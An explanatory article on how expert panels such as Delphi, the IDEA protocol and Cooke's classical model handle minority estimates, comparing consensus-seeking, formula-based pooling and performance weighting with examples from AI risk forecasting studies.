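# Minority estimates and consensus in expert panels on AI capabilities

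## How expert panels work and where a minority estimate can disappear

An expert panel is a group of specialists who answer the same questions so that an organiser can publish a joint result. Governments, companies and research groups use panels to estimate what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, how soon, and how much harm they might cause. The members seldom agree. Often most of the estimates are fairly close together, while one member or a handful gives a minority estimate, a number far from the rest. Whether and how a minority estimate appears in the published summary depends heavily on the panel's procedure, because nobody can check at the time who is right.

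### Why AI questions go to panels

Evidence about AI risks is limited and quickly goes out of date. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Officials may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Bengio and colleagues report that in a single year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Expert panels are slow by comparison. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They collected the first answers in September 2025 and published in June 2026, nine months later.

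Many of the outcomes also have no past frequency, so experts have to estimate their probability by judgement alone, whereas an insurer can count past house fires. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median estimate, which is the middle one when all the answers are put in order, was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

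In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) recommend the Delphi method, the best-known panel procedure, for questions about the future on which expert opinion is the only evidence. They caution that a Delphi may be the wrong tool where the evidence is strong.

### A classical Delphi, round by round

In a Delphi, panel members answer repeated anonymous questionnaires. Between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) gave its aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

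*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes an early panel on automation whose members estimated the year in which a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Each member first answered alone, and the answers ran as late as 2100. The facilitator (the person or team that runs a panel, writes its questions and summarises its answers) then sent everyone the median and the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers. Members could change their estimates, but anyone whose new answer lay outside that span had to supply a rationale, a written reason for going so much lower or higher than the others.

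In the third round, the members received a short summary of those reasons and revised their estimates again. Those still outside the span had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. The facilitator circulated these criticisms too, and the members made a fourth and final estimate. The final median was 1990, much earlier than at the start, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2000. No such machine existed by 2000, so the panel had converged on a date that was too early.

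Helmer deliberately placed the burden of proof on members whose estimates fall outside the span. Members inside it don't have to explain their estimates, even if they guessed. Helmer reports that members without strong convictions tended to move towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their estimates and defended them. When this works, it filters out careless extreme estimates. But a member who has a good argument and no time to write it down will behave just like one who has no argument.

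According to Khodyakov and colleagues, a Delphi ends when the answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus or when a set number of rounds is over. Two or three rounds are usually enough. Further rounds cause members to drop out and can produce what the manual calls "forced consensus", in which people who differ from the group change their answers just to finish the exercise.

Small choices by the facilitator also matter. Saeri and colleagues showed members histograms and other members' anonymous comments, and pre-filled each later questionnaire with the member's earlier answers. A member who changed nothing therefore kept their estimate, which takes some of the pressure off a dissenter. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds.

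Some later versions of the method do not aim for agreement. Organisers of a "policy Delphi" recruit people with opposed views to map the range of opinion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a version for AI in which experts estimate alone, discuss their differences and estimate again, without having to reach consensus or change their estimates.

### Meetings and one-off surveys

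RAND's researchers designed Delphi as an alternative to the round-table meeting. Helmer argued that the outcome of a meeting depends too much on the member with the greatest supposed authority or the loudest voice, on people's reluctance to abandon an opinion they have stated in public, and on the pull of the majority. Dalkey adds in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Delphi keeps members anonymous, which hides their rank, and summarizes their answers statistically, so a member can go on disagreeing without holding up the result.

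A lone dissenter in a meeting, however, can interrupt, ask the others for *their* reasons, or get the question changed, whereas in a Delphi those powers belong to the facilitator. Sackman (1974) also judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published.

A one-off survey questions each respondent only once. Respondents face no pressure to change their estimates, so their original disagreement remains in the data. Misunderstandings also go uncorrected, because respondents don't hear each other's reasoning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists further weaknesses: the wording of the question affects the answers, the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and a number in the question can pull estimates towards it.

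Summary charts can also omit disagreement that is present in the data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. In that analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all human tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and the middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60%. Earlier summary charts had shown a few randomly selected individual responses but no measure of that range.

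### What "consensus" can mean

Reports on panels use the word "consensus" for at least three different things.

Consensus can mean that the estimates are close. For questions with a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. The largest group that rated any single risk had 163 members, so even under this strict rule, 16 of them could have chosen the far end of the scale without preventing consensus. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to the probability of catastrophic harm, on which members differed sharply, and reported averages instead.

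Consensus can also mean that the answers have stopped changing, but stable answers can still be far apart. In a table in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, a paper on Delphi methods, one item's median importance rating was 4 in each of three rounds, yet individual ratings in the last round still ranged from 3 to 8.

In the remaining sense, consensus means a text that nobody blocks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is one such text, and it summarizes points on which AI researchers agree. People who would give very different probabilities can all accept the sentence "more research is needed", so agreement on a text is little evidence of agreement on numbers. Some joint texts require even less agreement. Outside reviewers comment on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the writing team decides which comments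 to adopt. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser.

### Who is in the minority

Minorities on a panel differ in kind, and a panel that treats them all alike will mishandle some. The simplest case is the lone outlier, a member whose estimate is far from everyone else's. That member may have made a slip, misread the question or noticed something the others missed, and the panel cannot tell which from the number alone.

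A cluster is a group of members whose estimates are close to each other but far from the majority's. Helmer saw panels split into what looked like two schools of thought, and suspected that the two groups were using different data or interpreting the same data differently. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the 2023 survey. When asked about machines taking over every occupation by 2080 or 2100, many researchers gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near one. When a panel splits this way, the median can fall between the two groups, at a value that hardly any member would give.

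A panel member may also reject the question, or the model of the world behind it. Saeri and colleagues encountered this when they asked about harm to AI systems themselves. Their severity scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which included harm to AI systems. Several experts wrote that their ratings reflected doubts about the framing, not a judgement of how much the risk mattered. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their figures and warned readers not to take the low scores as a verdict on the risk. Without the written comments, the low ratings would have looked like ordinary answers.

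### Five members and one harmful event

A hypothetical panel shows how a minority estimate gets lost. Five experts estimate the chance that a harmful event will happen within five years at 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 60%. The median is 3%. With the second and fourth values as quartiles, the middle half runs from 3% to 5%, so the facilitator asks the members at 2% and 60% to explain their estimates, even though 2% is only one percentage point from the median.

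The fifth member reads the summary and revises to 10%. They may have learned of a safeguard from another member's comment, or been tired of being the odd one out. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron found in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014) that estimates tend to draw together once people see each other's answers. The final figures look the same whichever reason led the fifth member to revise.

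Next, the panel reports its median, 3%. The median depends only on the middle answer, so it would also have been 3% without the revision, or if the fifth member had said 6% or 99%. A larger panel can have the same problem. In a panel of 500 with the same proportions, 100 experts would estimate 60% and the median would still be 3%. The choice of formula matters a good deal here, because the revision lowers the plain average of the five answers from 14.6% to 4.6%.

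Finally, someone summarizes the result for busy readers as "experts consider this unlikely". That summary is defensible, but it could describe a median of 30% or 3%, and it doesn't show that one of those experts initially thought the event more likely than not.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. A reader who has the individual final answers can see the estimates that the adjective and the median hide. But the reader can see that the member moved from 60% to 10% only if the facilitator kept the first-round answers, and can learn why only if the member wrote down a reason.

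### Calibration and spread

The natural way to judge whether the fifth member was wrong is to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 3% of the events rated at 3% happen, and about 60% of those rated at 60%. Measuring calibration takes many settled questions, and the panel has only one. If the event happens, that is strong evidence for the fifth member's estimate, which made it twenty times as likely as a 3% estimate did. If five years pass without the event, that is only weak evidence for the others' estimate, because they gave that outcome a 97% chance and the fifth member gave it 40%, a ratio of about 2.4.

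High estimates do not necessarily deserve belief. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They point out that their panel members were risk specialists without a track record in forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

Spread is how far the members' estimates lie from one another. In the invented panel, the estimates span 58 percentage points at first and 8 after the revision. Readers easily confuse spread with the uncertainty of the average. Saeri and colleagues give a mean catastrophe probability of 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the mean, so recruiting more experts would tend to narrow it even if the experts disagreed just as much.

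Disagreement between panel members is separate from each member's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, tried to measure the two separately in a survey of 339 experts. They attributed 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to the experts' own uncertainty. On one question, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered medicines to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected less than 10%.

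A narrow spread of estimates is at best weak evidence that they are accurate. Dalkey tested students on almanac questions with known answers and found that the average error rose with the spread, but the correlation across individual questions was only 0.26. The errors were also larger than random scatter around the truth would produce, so people who agreed closely could share the same bias.

People disagree about how the panel should handle its fifth member's estimate. Some favour working towards agreement, with all five exchanging reasons until their estimates converge or they can name the point that divides them. Others favour combining independent estimates, which means keeping the five first answers from influencing one another and calculating the joint figure with a formula chosen beforehand. Others would publish the disagreement, printing the 60% next to the 3% with the reasons for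 each.

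## The case for working towards agreement

People who favour working towards agreement point out that panel members know different things. In the hypothetical panel, the member who says 60% may have read an accident report that the other four haven't, but may not have heard of a safeguard that one of them knows about. Combining the first answers with a formula doesn't share this information among the members. If they exchange reasons and estimate again, all five can use both pieces of information, and their estimates should move closer together because they rest on the same evidence.

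The exchange also gives a dissenter a motive to speak up. According to a guide to Delphi in the series Resource papers in action research, a member who believes an unusual estimate is justified will look for information that might persuade the others, and if the estimate is informed, the others learn something. Dalkey was more guarded, noting that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members but also at least as much misinformation, which a bad procedure may collect.

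### Seven experts and the atomic bomb

Delphi became known through a military experiment. For a RAND report of November 1951, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki type the Soviet Union would need to do the United States irreparable damage. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the seven as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The report stayed secret for ten years, and the journal article followed in 1963.

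The experts answered anonymously and at first gave figures from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds of questionnaires, the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360, so the highest figure was little more than twice the lowest, down from a hundred times. An air force can plan around the narrower range but can do very little with the original one.

Nobody could check the answer, so the experiment showed only that anonymous questionnaires can bring experts' estimates closer together. That was useful to know in 1951, but the estimates would have narrowed in the same way if the expert who said 5,000 had been right.

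### The theory of errors

Dalkey later gave a reason to expect estimates to narrow towards the truth, an argument other researchers call the theory of errors. The theory divides a panel into holdouts, who keep their first estimate after seeing the group's answers, and swingers, who change theirs.

The argument has two premises. The first is that the holdouts' average first estimate is closer to the truth than the swingers' average or the whole group's. The usual explanation is that people who know more have more reason to keep their estimates. The second premise is that the swingers, on average, move towards the group's average.

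The group's average lies between the holdouts' average and the swingers' average. When the swingers move towards the group's average, they therefore pull it towards the holdouts' average, which is closer to the truth. The group's average may overshoot the true value, but as long as it stops short of the holdouts' average, it ends up nearer the truth than it began.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and five members estimate 90, 110, 150, 200 and 250. Their mean is 160. The facilitator circulates the median, 150. The three lowest members keep their estimates, and the other two move halfway to the median, to 175 and 200. The mean falls to 145, which is closer to the true answer. Nobody has learned anything new about the subject, but the mean has improved because the members who knew least changed their estimates.

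But the median is still 150. Dalkey pointed out that a median cannot change unless somebody crosses it, and members who merely drift towards it never do. If the member at 200 reads a good argument and drops to 120 instead of 175, the median falls to 120. Since most panels report a median, the theory of errors explains less than it seems to. A panel that wants a better median needs members to change their minds for a reason, rather than just move towards the group's answer.

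### What members have to know about themselves

If the true answer is instead 250, the same five estimates and revisions move the mean away from the truth, from 160 to 145. The member whose original estimate was exactly right has moved to 200. The panel's figures are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart.

The theory of errors therefore assumes that members differ in how much they know and have a fair idea of whether they know more or less than the rest. It also assumes that they act on that idea, so that those who keep their estimates do so because they are well informed and not because they are stubborn, senior or too busy to reconsider. Anonymity hides rank, as Delphi's designers intended, but it can also make relative knowledge harder to judge by hiding the fact that one member has worked on the problem for twenty years.

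In Dalkey's experiments with students and almanac questions, members who kept their first answers were more accurate on average, and where the median changed, it improved about 64% of the time. But these members also tended to have started close to the median, and the further a member started from it, the more likely that member was to move. Some may have kept their answers because they knew the subject, others because the feedback gave them no reason to change. The difference hardly matters on almanac questions, where the middle of the group is usually a better guess than most individual answers, but it matters a great deal to a well-informed member with a minority estimate, who faces the strongest pull towards the median.

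The evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. Dalkey found that a group's combined rating of its own competence on a question meaningfully indicated how accurate the group's answer was. But Sackman found little or no relation between confidence and accuracy in most of the experiments available by 1974. Both findings can be true, since people may sense that a question is hard for everyone without knowing which of them is best placed to answer it, which is the knowledge the theory of errors depends on.

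Working towards agreement probably works better with experts than with students. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reasoned that people asked for the diameter of Jupiter have little basis for keeping a first guess and will sensibly drift towards the average of other people's guesses, while experts should resist until they see some value in the feedback. They cite a 1971 study of computing staff and naval personnel whose panels grew more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. For an AI panel, it is therefore important to know whether a question about, say, biological weapons went to biologists or to everyone.

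### Misread questions and usable answers

Supporters of agreement also have a more practical argument, which doesn't depend on who gives way to whom. They think much of the apparent disagreement in a first round comes from members understanding the question differently.

Sackman, a critic of Delphi, describes a 1971 study in which Paul Baran, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, asked a panel about information services that households might one day use from home. For a service that would print records of financial transactions, the first estimates of the average value of a transaction ranged from one cent to 100 dollars. Estimates of the share of the market that the service would reach within five years of its mass introduction ranged from 5% to 90%. The study did not specify what equipment people would use, how governments would regulate the services or how much public money would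 support them. Two members could therefore give very different figures because they pictured different services, even if they agreed on all the important points.

When panel members have different services in mind, averaging their answers produces a figure for a service that none of them meant. Rowe and Wright argue that interaction can reduce errors that come from misunderstanding or incomplete knowledge. In the classical form of Delphi that they describe, members first say in an open round what the issues are, and the facilitator builds the questionnaire from their replies. Rowe and Wright also recommend collecting anonymous reasons from every member, whereas the older practice was to ask only those with outlying estimates. Members who give the same number may have different reasons for it, and those with estimates in the middle of the range may also have misread the question.

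Agreement also helps the person who has to use the panel's result. A regulator deciding whether to require a safety test before a company releases an AI model has only two options, and five conflicting estimates don't settle which to choose. Dalkey thought the most uncomfortable thing about expert opinion for a decision-maker was that equally qualified experts give different answers to the same question. A group response replaces those answers with one representative opinion.

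A formula can also produce a single opinion, without any discussion, but supporters of a joint process believe it makes members more willing to stand behind the outcome. Dalkey reported from experience that panel members accepted the results of a Delphi more readily than agreements they had reached by more direct means. Acceptance matters if the experts or their employers will have to carry out whatever follows. It is not the same as accuracy, though, and Dalkey left open whether decision-makers would do better to look at the full distribution of answers.

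### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a recent text of this kind. It came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed which research would make AI systems safer. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Chinese universities, and officials from several governments. The text contains a long list of research problems, grouped into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after their release.

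A committee of eight prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and from lists of research priorities that companies, governments and academics had already published. It sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The aim was to set out "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The account of this process includes no vote and no rule for handling objections that remain after the last round of comments.

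The organisers drafted the text in ways that avoided many objections. They left out research on AI policy, where the participants' governments and employers have conflicting interests. They defined contested terms such as "artificial general intelligence" for this document only, without claiming that their definitions were better than others. They tried to be inclusive when participants suggested topics, and they drew attention to "areas of mutual interest", research that even rivals gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information.

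These are sensible ways to get competitors to agree on a text, but they deal with some objections better than others. A participant who thinks the draft has missed a topic can ask the committee to add it, but one who thinks most of the listed research won't help, or that the danger is far smaller than the text implies, has no obvious amendment to propose. That participant can accept the wording or stay off the list of contributors, and either way the reader won't learn of the objection.

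The organisers used much the same procedure for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a meeting of participants from 13 countries in May 2026 and reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". It also contains a few forecasts, including one that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible "within months or years", which could mean next spring or eight years from now. A research funder can still act on the accompanying priorities, which include clearer studies of how much AI helps an attacker and better safeguards for models that anyone can download. But the agreed wording is little help in judging how urgent the work is.

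### Sackman's objection

In a 1974 critique, republished the following year as *Delphi Critique*, Sackman accepted that agreement can be valuable when people reach it by learning from one another and debating the matter, but argued that Delphi produces only the appearance of such agreement.

In Sackman's view, the feedback is the most harmful part of the process. Once members see the median, they have in effect seen the "correct" answer, because they know that the organisers will present some such figure as the panel's best estimate. Only those who don't conform have to write a justification. By the third or fourth round, even the most stubborn members may give in to spare everyone another round of the same questions. Sackman also cited Dalkey's finding that members' estimates converged just as well when they saw only the medians as when they saw both medians and reasons. If the arguments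 were changing members' minds, one would expect including them to make a difference.

Sackman compared Delphi to a psychological experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People in a completely dark room looked at a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. They first judged alone how far it moved, and their answers varied widely. They then judged in groups of two or three, where they could hear one another's answers, and over three more sessions they converged on a common figure, even though the light had not moved. Sackman noted that Delphi panels also typically converge within three or four rounds.

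The participants in Sherif's dark room had no information to share, so only group influence could bring their answers together. Engineers who estimate when a machine will pass a particular test do have information, and some have more than others. The comparison with Sherif's experiment is therefore strongest for questions about which the whole panel knows very little. Some of the questions that AI panels face come close to this, such as the chance of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

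Supporters expect discussion to reveal that members have understood a question differently. Sackman thought the typical one-sentence Delphi question was too vague for that, and that members could converge on a number without agreeing on what it referred to. Sackman recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked. This went further than the evidence, since Sackman had examined only about 150 of several hundred studies and acknowledged having suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

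Delphi's defenders reply that agreement was never the only aim. Helmer's 1967 paper, quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, had already argued that the method could clarify an issue even when the group reached no consensus. Dalkey thought the statistical summary protected against conformity, but had also seen that the feedback could encourage it. After finding that the students' estimates converged more than their gain in accuracy justified, Dalkey proposed telling each member only where their estimate ranked in the group, so that they would have no median to aim at. Rowe and Wright, writing much later, consider it a mistake to run more rounds to try to force a consensus when members have fundamental reasons for different forecasts.

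This is a good answer to the claim that Delphi has to manufacture agreement, but a less convincing description of what people have used Delphi for. Dalkey and Helmer's article gave a reliable consensus as the purpose of the method, and RAND's current guidance, by Khodyakov and colleagues, still describes a panel's consensus as a form of evidence. An organiser who offers agreement as evidence needs to answer Sackman's question of how the members came to agree. The final median doesn't show this, and Sackman complained that most Delphi investigators did not report how far apart the first-round answers had been.

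## The case for combining independent estimates by formula

Sackman's question of how panel members came to agree doesn't arise when individual estimates are pooled, or combined by a formula, because nobody asks the members to agree. Supporters of pooling still want members to share evidence and criticise one another's reasoning. But each member then gives a final estimate in private, and a formula that the organiser announced beforehand combines the estimates into a joint figure.

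The statistical argument for pooling is that individual errors partly cancel out, as long as members don't all make the same ones. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance (average squared size) σ². If the errors are independent, the mean of n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, so averaging nine estimates cuts the variance to a ninth. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which can't fall below ρσ² however many people join. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of nine estimates has a larger error variance than the mean of two independent ones.

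When members copy each other's numbers, their estimates become more correlated and the panel gains no information. Exchanging evidence may also raise the correlation, because members come to rely on the same facts, but it improves each estimate. Supporters of pooling therefore want members to discuss the evidence without pressure to converge.

### Four formulas and one panel

The five members of the hypothetical panel estimated the probability of a harmful event at 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 60%. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the estimates of n members, and x₁ to xₙ are the same estimates sorted from lowest to highest. The last two columns show what happens if one member gives a more extreme answer.

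| Rule | Formula | Result | If 60% becomes 99% | If 2% becomes 0.002% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 (here 1/5 each) | 14.6% | 22.4% | 14.2% |
| Median | xₘ, with m = (n + 1)/2 when n is odd | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Trimmed mean | (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ)/(n − 2k), which drops the k lowest and k highest (here k = 1) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ); the pooled probability is o/(1 + o) | 6.4% | 13.7% | 1.7% |

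The last rule uses odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five members' odds are about 0.020, 0.031, 0.031, 0.053 and 1.5. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives odds of about 0.069, or a probability of 6.4%.

The highest result is almost five times the lowest, so an organiser who chooses the formula after seeing the answers can largely determine the result.

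### What each rule assumes about a lone estimate

An equal-weight linear pool gives the same probability as choosing one member at random and believing that person. This is reasonable when members hold rival accounts of how the world works and nobody can tell which is right. In this pool, the fifth member supplies 12 of the 14.6 percentage points. But for rare events, high estimates affect the result much more than low ones. If one member lowers an estimate a thousandfold, from 2% to 0.002%, the result falls by less than half a percentage point.

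A median ignores how far the fifth member's estimate is from the others. This is sensible if members may misplace a decimal point, misread the question or exaggerate to sway the result, but it is a bad choice if the organiser recruited the fifth member because they have seen evidence the others haven't.

The trimmed mean is a compromise between these two. It suits a panel that expects an occasional gross error at either end and cannot check the estimates. Here it removes the 2% as well as the 60%, although nobody had any reason to doubt the 2%. Once a facilitator has confirmed with the fifth member that the 60% was not a mistake, dropping it is hard to defend.

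The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members disagree by multiples and are all estimating the same underlying odds with some noise. A lone low estimate counts as much as a lone high one. The rule also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five members learn of an incident that doubles the odds of the event. The result is 12.1% whether the members update before pooling or the organiser updates the pooled figure. The linear pool gives 20.0% if the members update first and 25.5% if the organiser updates the pooled figure. The drawback of the geometric mean is that a single answer of 0% forces the result to 0%, so an organiser has to forbid answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

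The right rule therefore depends on *why* the fifth member is alone, which a formula can't find out. Somebody has to ask.

### Discussion without agreement

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) includes that conversation. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better advice on biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps. Members first research the questions and answer alone. For each quantity they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. They give the bounds first so that they consider extreme outcomes before settling on a best guess.

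The facilitator then shows everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and members don't have to reach consensus. Members then answer again in private, and the analyst usually takes the plain average. Hemming and colleagues advise the group to find out whether there is a good reason for an outlier, and to remove it only if it is clearly and uncontroversially wrong, for instance because it lies outside the possible range.

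In one example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at a site on the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every member but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After discussion, three members, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Taking the median would have removed most of the outlier's influence without any discussion, but it would have done so even if the outlier had been right.

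That question came from a larger test. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 participants in eight randomly assigned groups 14 questions about future conditions on the reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Reef monitoring supplied the answers fairly quickly, which rarely happens with emerging technologies. Researchers have still used the protocol to assess such technologies. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored possible developments anonymously in both rounds and did not seek consensus.

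IDEA usually ends by averaging the members' lower bounds and their upper bounds, which can still hide a minority view. If one member is confident that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and another that it lies between 90 and 100, the averaged range is 45 to 55, which both consider wrong. A mixture, or linear pool, instead combines the members' whole probability distributions, and here it would put half the probability on each member's range. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that averaging bounds performed poorly against combining full distributions in large comparisons using data from 73 expert studies. They still recommend averaging bounds for now, because it is quick and participants understand it.

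### Weighting members by their record

So far every member has counted equally. An organiser might want to give better judges more weight, but they are hard to identify. Like Sackman, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that confidence is a poor guide. The IDEA researchers found that seniority and publications are poor guides too, and they consider past performance on closely related tasks the best guide.

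The decision analyst Roger Cooke built the classical model on that idea. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that members answer both the questions the panel exists to answer and test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, members give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

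These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the analyst scores the match. If sₖ is the share of the N true answers that fell in interval k and pₖ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

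and looks up the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score. An information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be calibrated by giving enormous ones. The member's weight in a linear pool is proportional to the product of the two scores, and members whose calibration falls below a cut-off get a weight of zero.

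Colson and Cooke illustrate the calibration score with an expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities. If the expert is well calibrated, three or more of the ten true values will fall outside the ranges about 7% of the time, and four or more about 1% of the time. Calibration scores therefore differ between experts by several orders of magnitude, while information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

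Suppose the fifth member of the hypothetical panel missed one test question out of ten and the other four missed four each. Using this simplified score, with equal information scores and no cut-off, the fifth member gets about 93% of the weight and the pooled estimate rises to 56%. If the fifth member missed four and the others missed one each, the fifth member gets 0.5% of the weight and the estimate is 3.5%. This is the only rule discussed here that can distinguish an outlier who is usually right from one who is usually wrong.

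It also relies heavily on ten questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten questions are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The method's results are good, but it has rarely been tested on questions other than those used to set the weights. Across 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a strong argument for checking experts' accuracy. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of those 33 studies, but that comparison scored the combined estimates on the same questions that had set the weights. *Expert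 Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same criticism of an earlier set of 45 cases, in which Cooke's method beat equal weights 44 times on a measure taken from the method itself.

### Test questions about AI

One objection is that AI panels often have no good test questions. Colson and Cooke want questions from the experts' own field and don't think almanac questions are adequate. But no AI catastrophe has ever killed a tenth of humanity, so a panel estimating that risk can't be tested on past cases.

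The outcomes of some AI forecasts are now known, however, and more become known every few months. An organiser could ask members to predict how a forthcoming model will score on a published test, or the length of coding task that AI agents will be able to finish a year from now. The classical model allows test questions whose answers become known during the study. A nine-month panel, like the one run by Saeri and colleagues, could include quite a few.

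Such questions are less independent than they look, though. Calleo shows that when test questions share a common cause, one surprise can make a perfectly calibrated expert miss many of them at once. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, sets of 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Most questions about AI capabilities depend on the same cause, the overall pace of progress. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, a member who always predicts rapid progress will do well on all of them, but those correct answers will be little more evidence of skill than a single one.

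The subject of the questions also matters. Skill at predicting benchmark scores is probably a fair guide to someone's judgement about next year's capabilities, but it is a much weaker guide to their estimates of how many criminals would use those capabilities, or how much damage they would do.

### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues did not weight their experts by past accuracy in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their December 2025 study for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, estimated how much AI would increase the yearly damage from several types of cyberattack. For one of these, ransomware attacks on small companies, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

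The experts estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage when it does. They followed IDEA's two rounds, and people with strong forecasting records led the online workshop in between. For each factor, the experts imagined five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest task an AI system could solve on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

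To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range. A computer then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions alone, calculated the resulting damage, and repeated this many times. The result is a mixture that weights each expert equally. One dissenter among nine supplies about 11% of the draws, and those draws stay in the final distribution however far they are from the rest.

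Drawing every factor from the same expert also preserves how that expert's estimates fit together. Suppose one expert expects 10 successful attacks costing 1 million dollars each, and another expects 100 costing 10 million each. Their totals are 10 million and 1 billion dollars, and the mixture includes both. Averaging each factor first gives 55 attacks at 5.5 million each, or about 300 million dollars, a total that neither expert expects.

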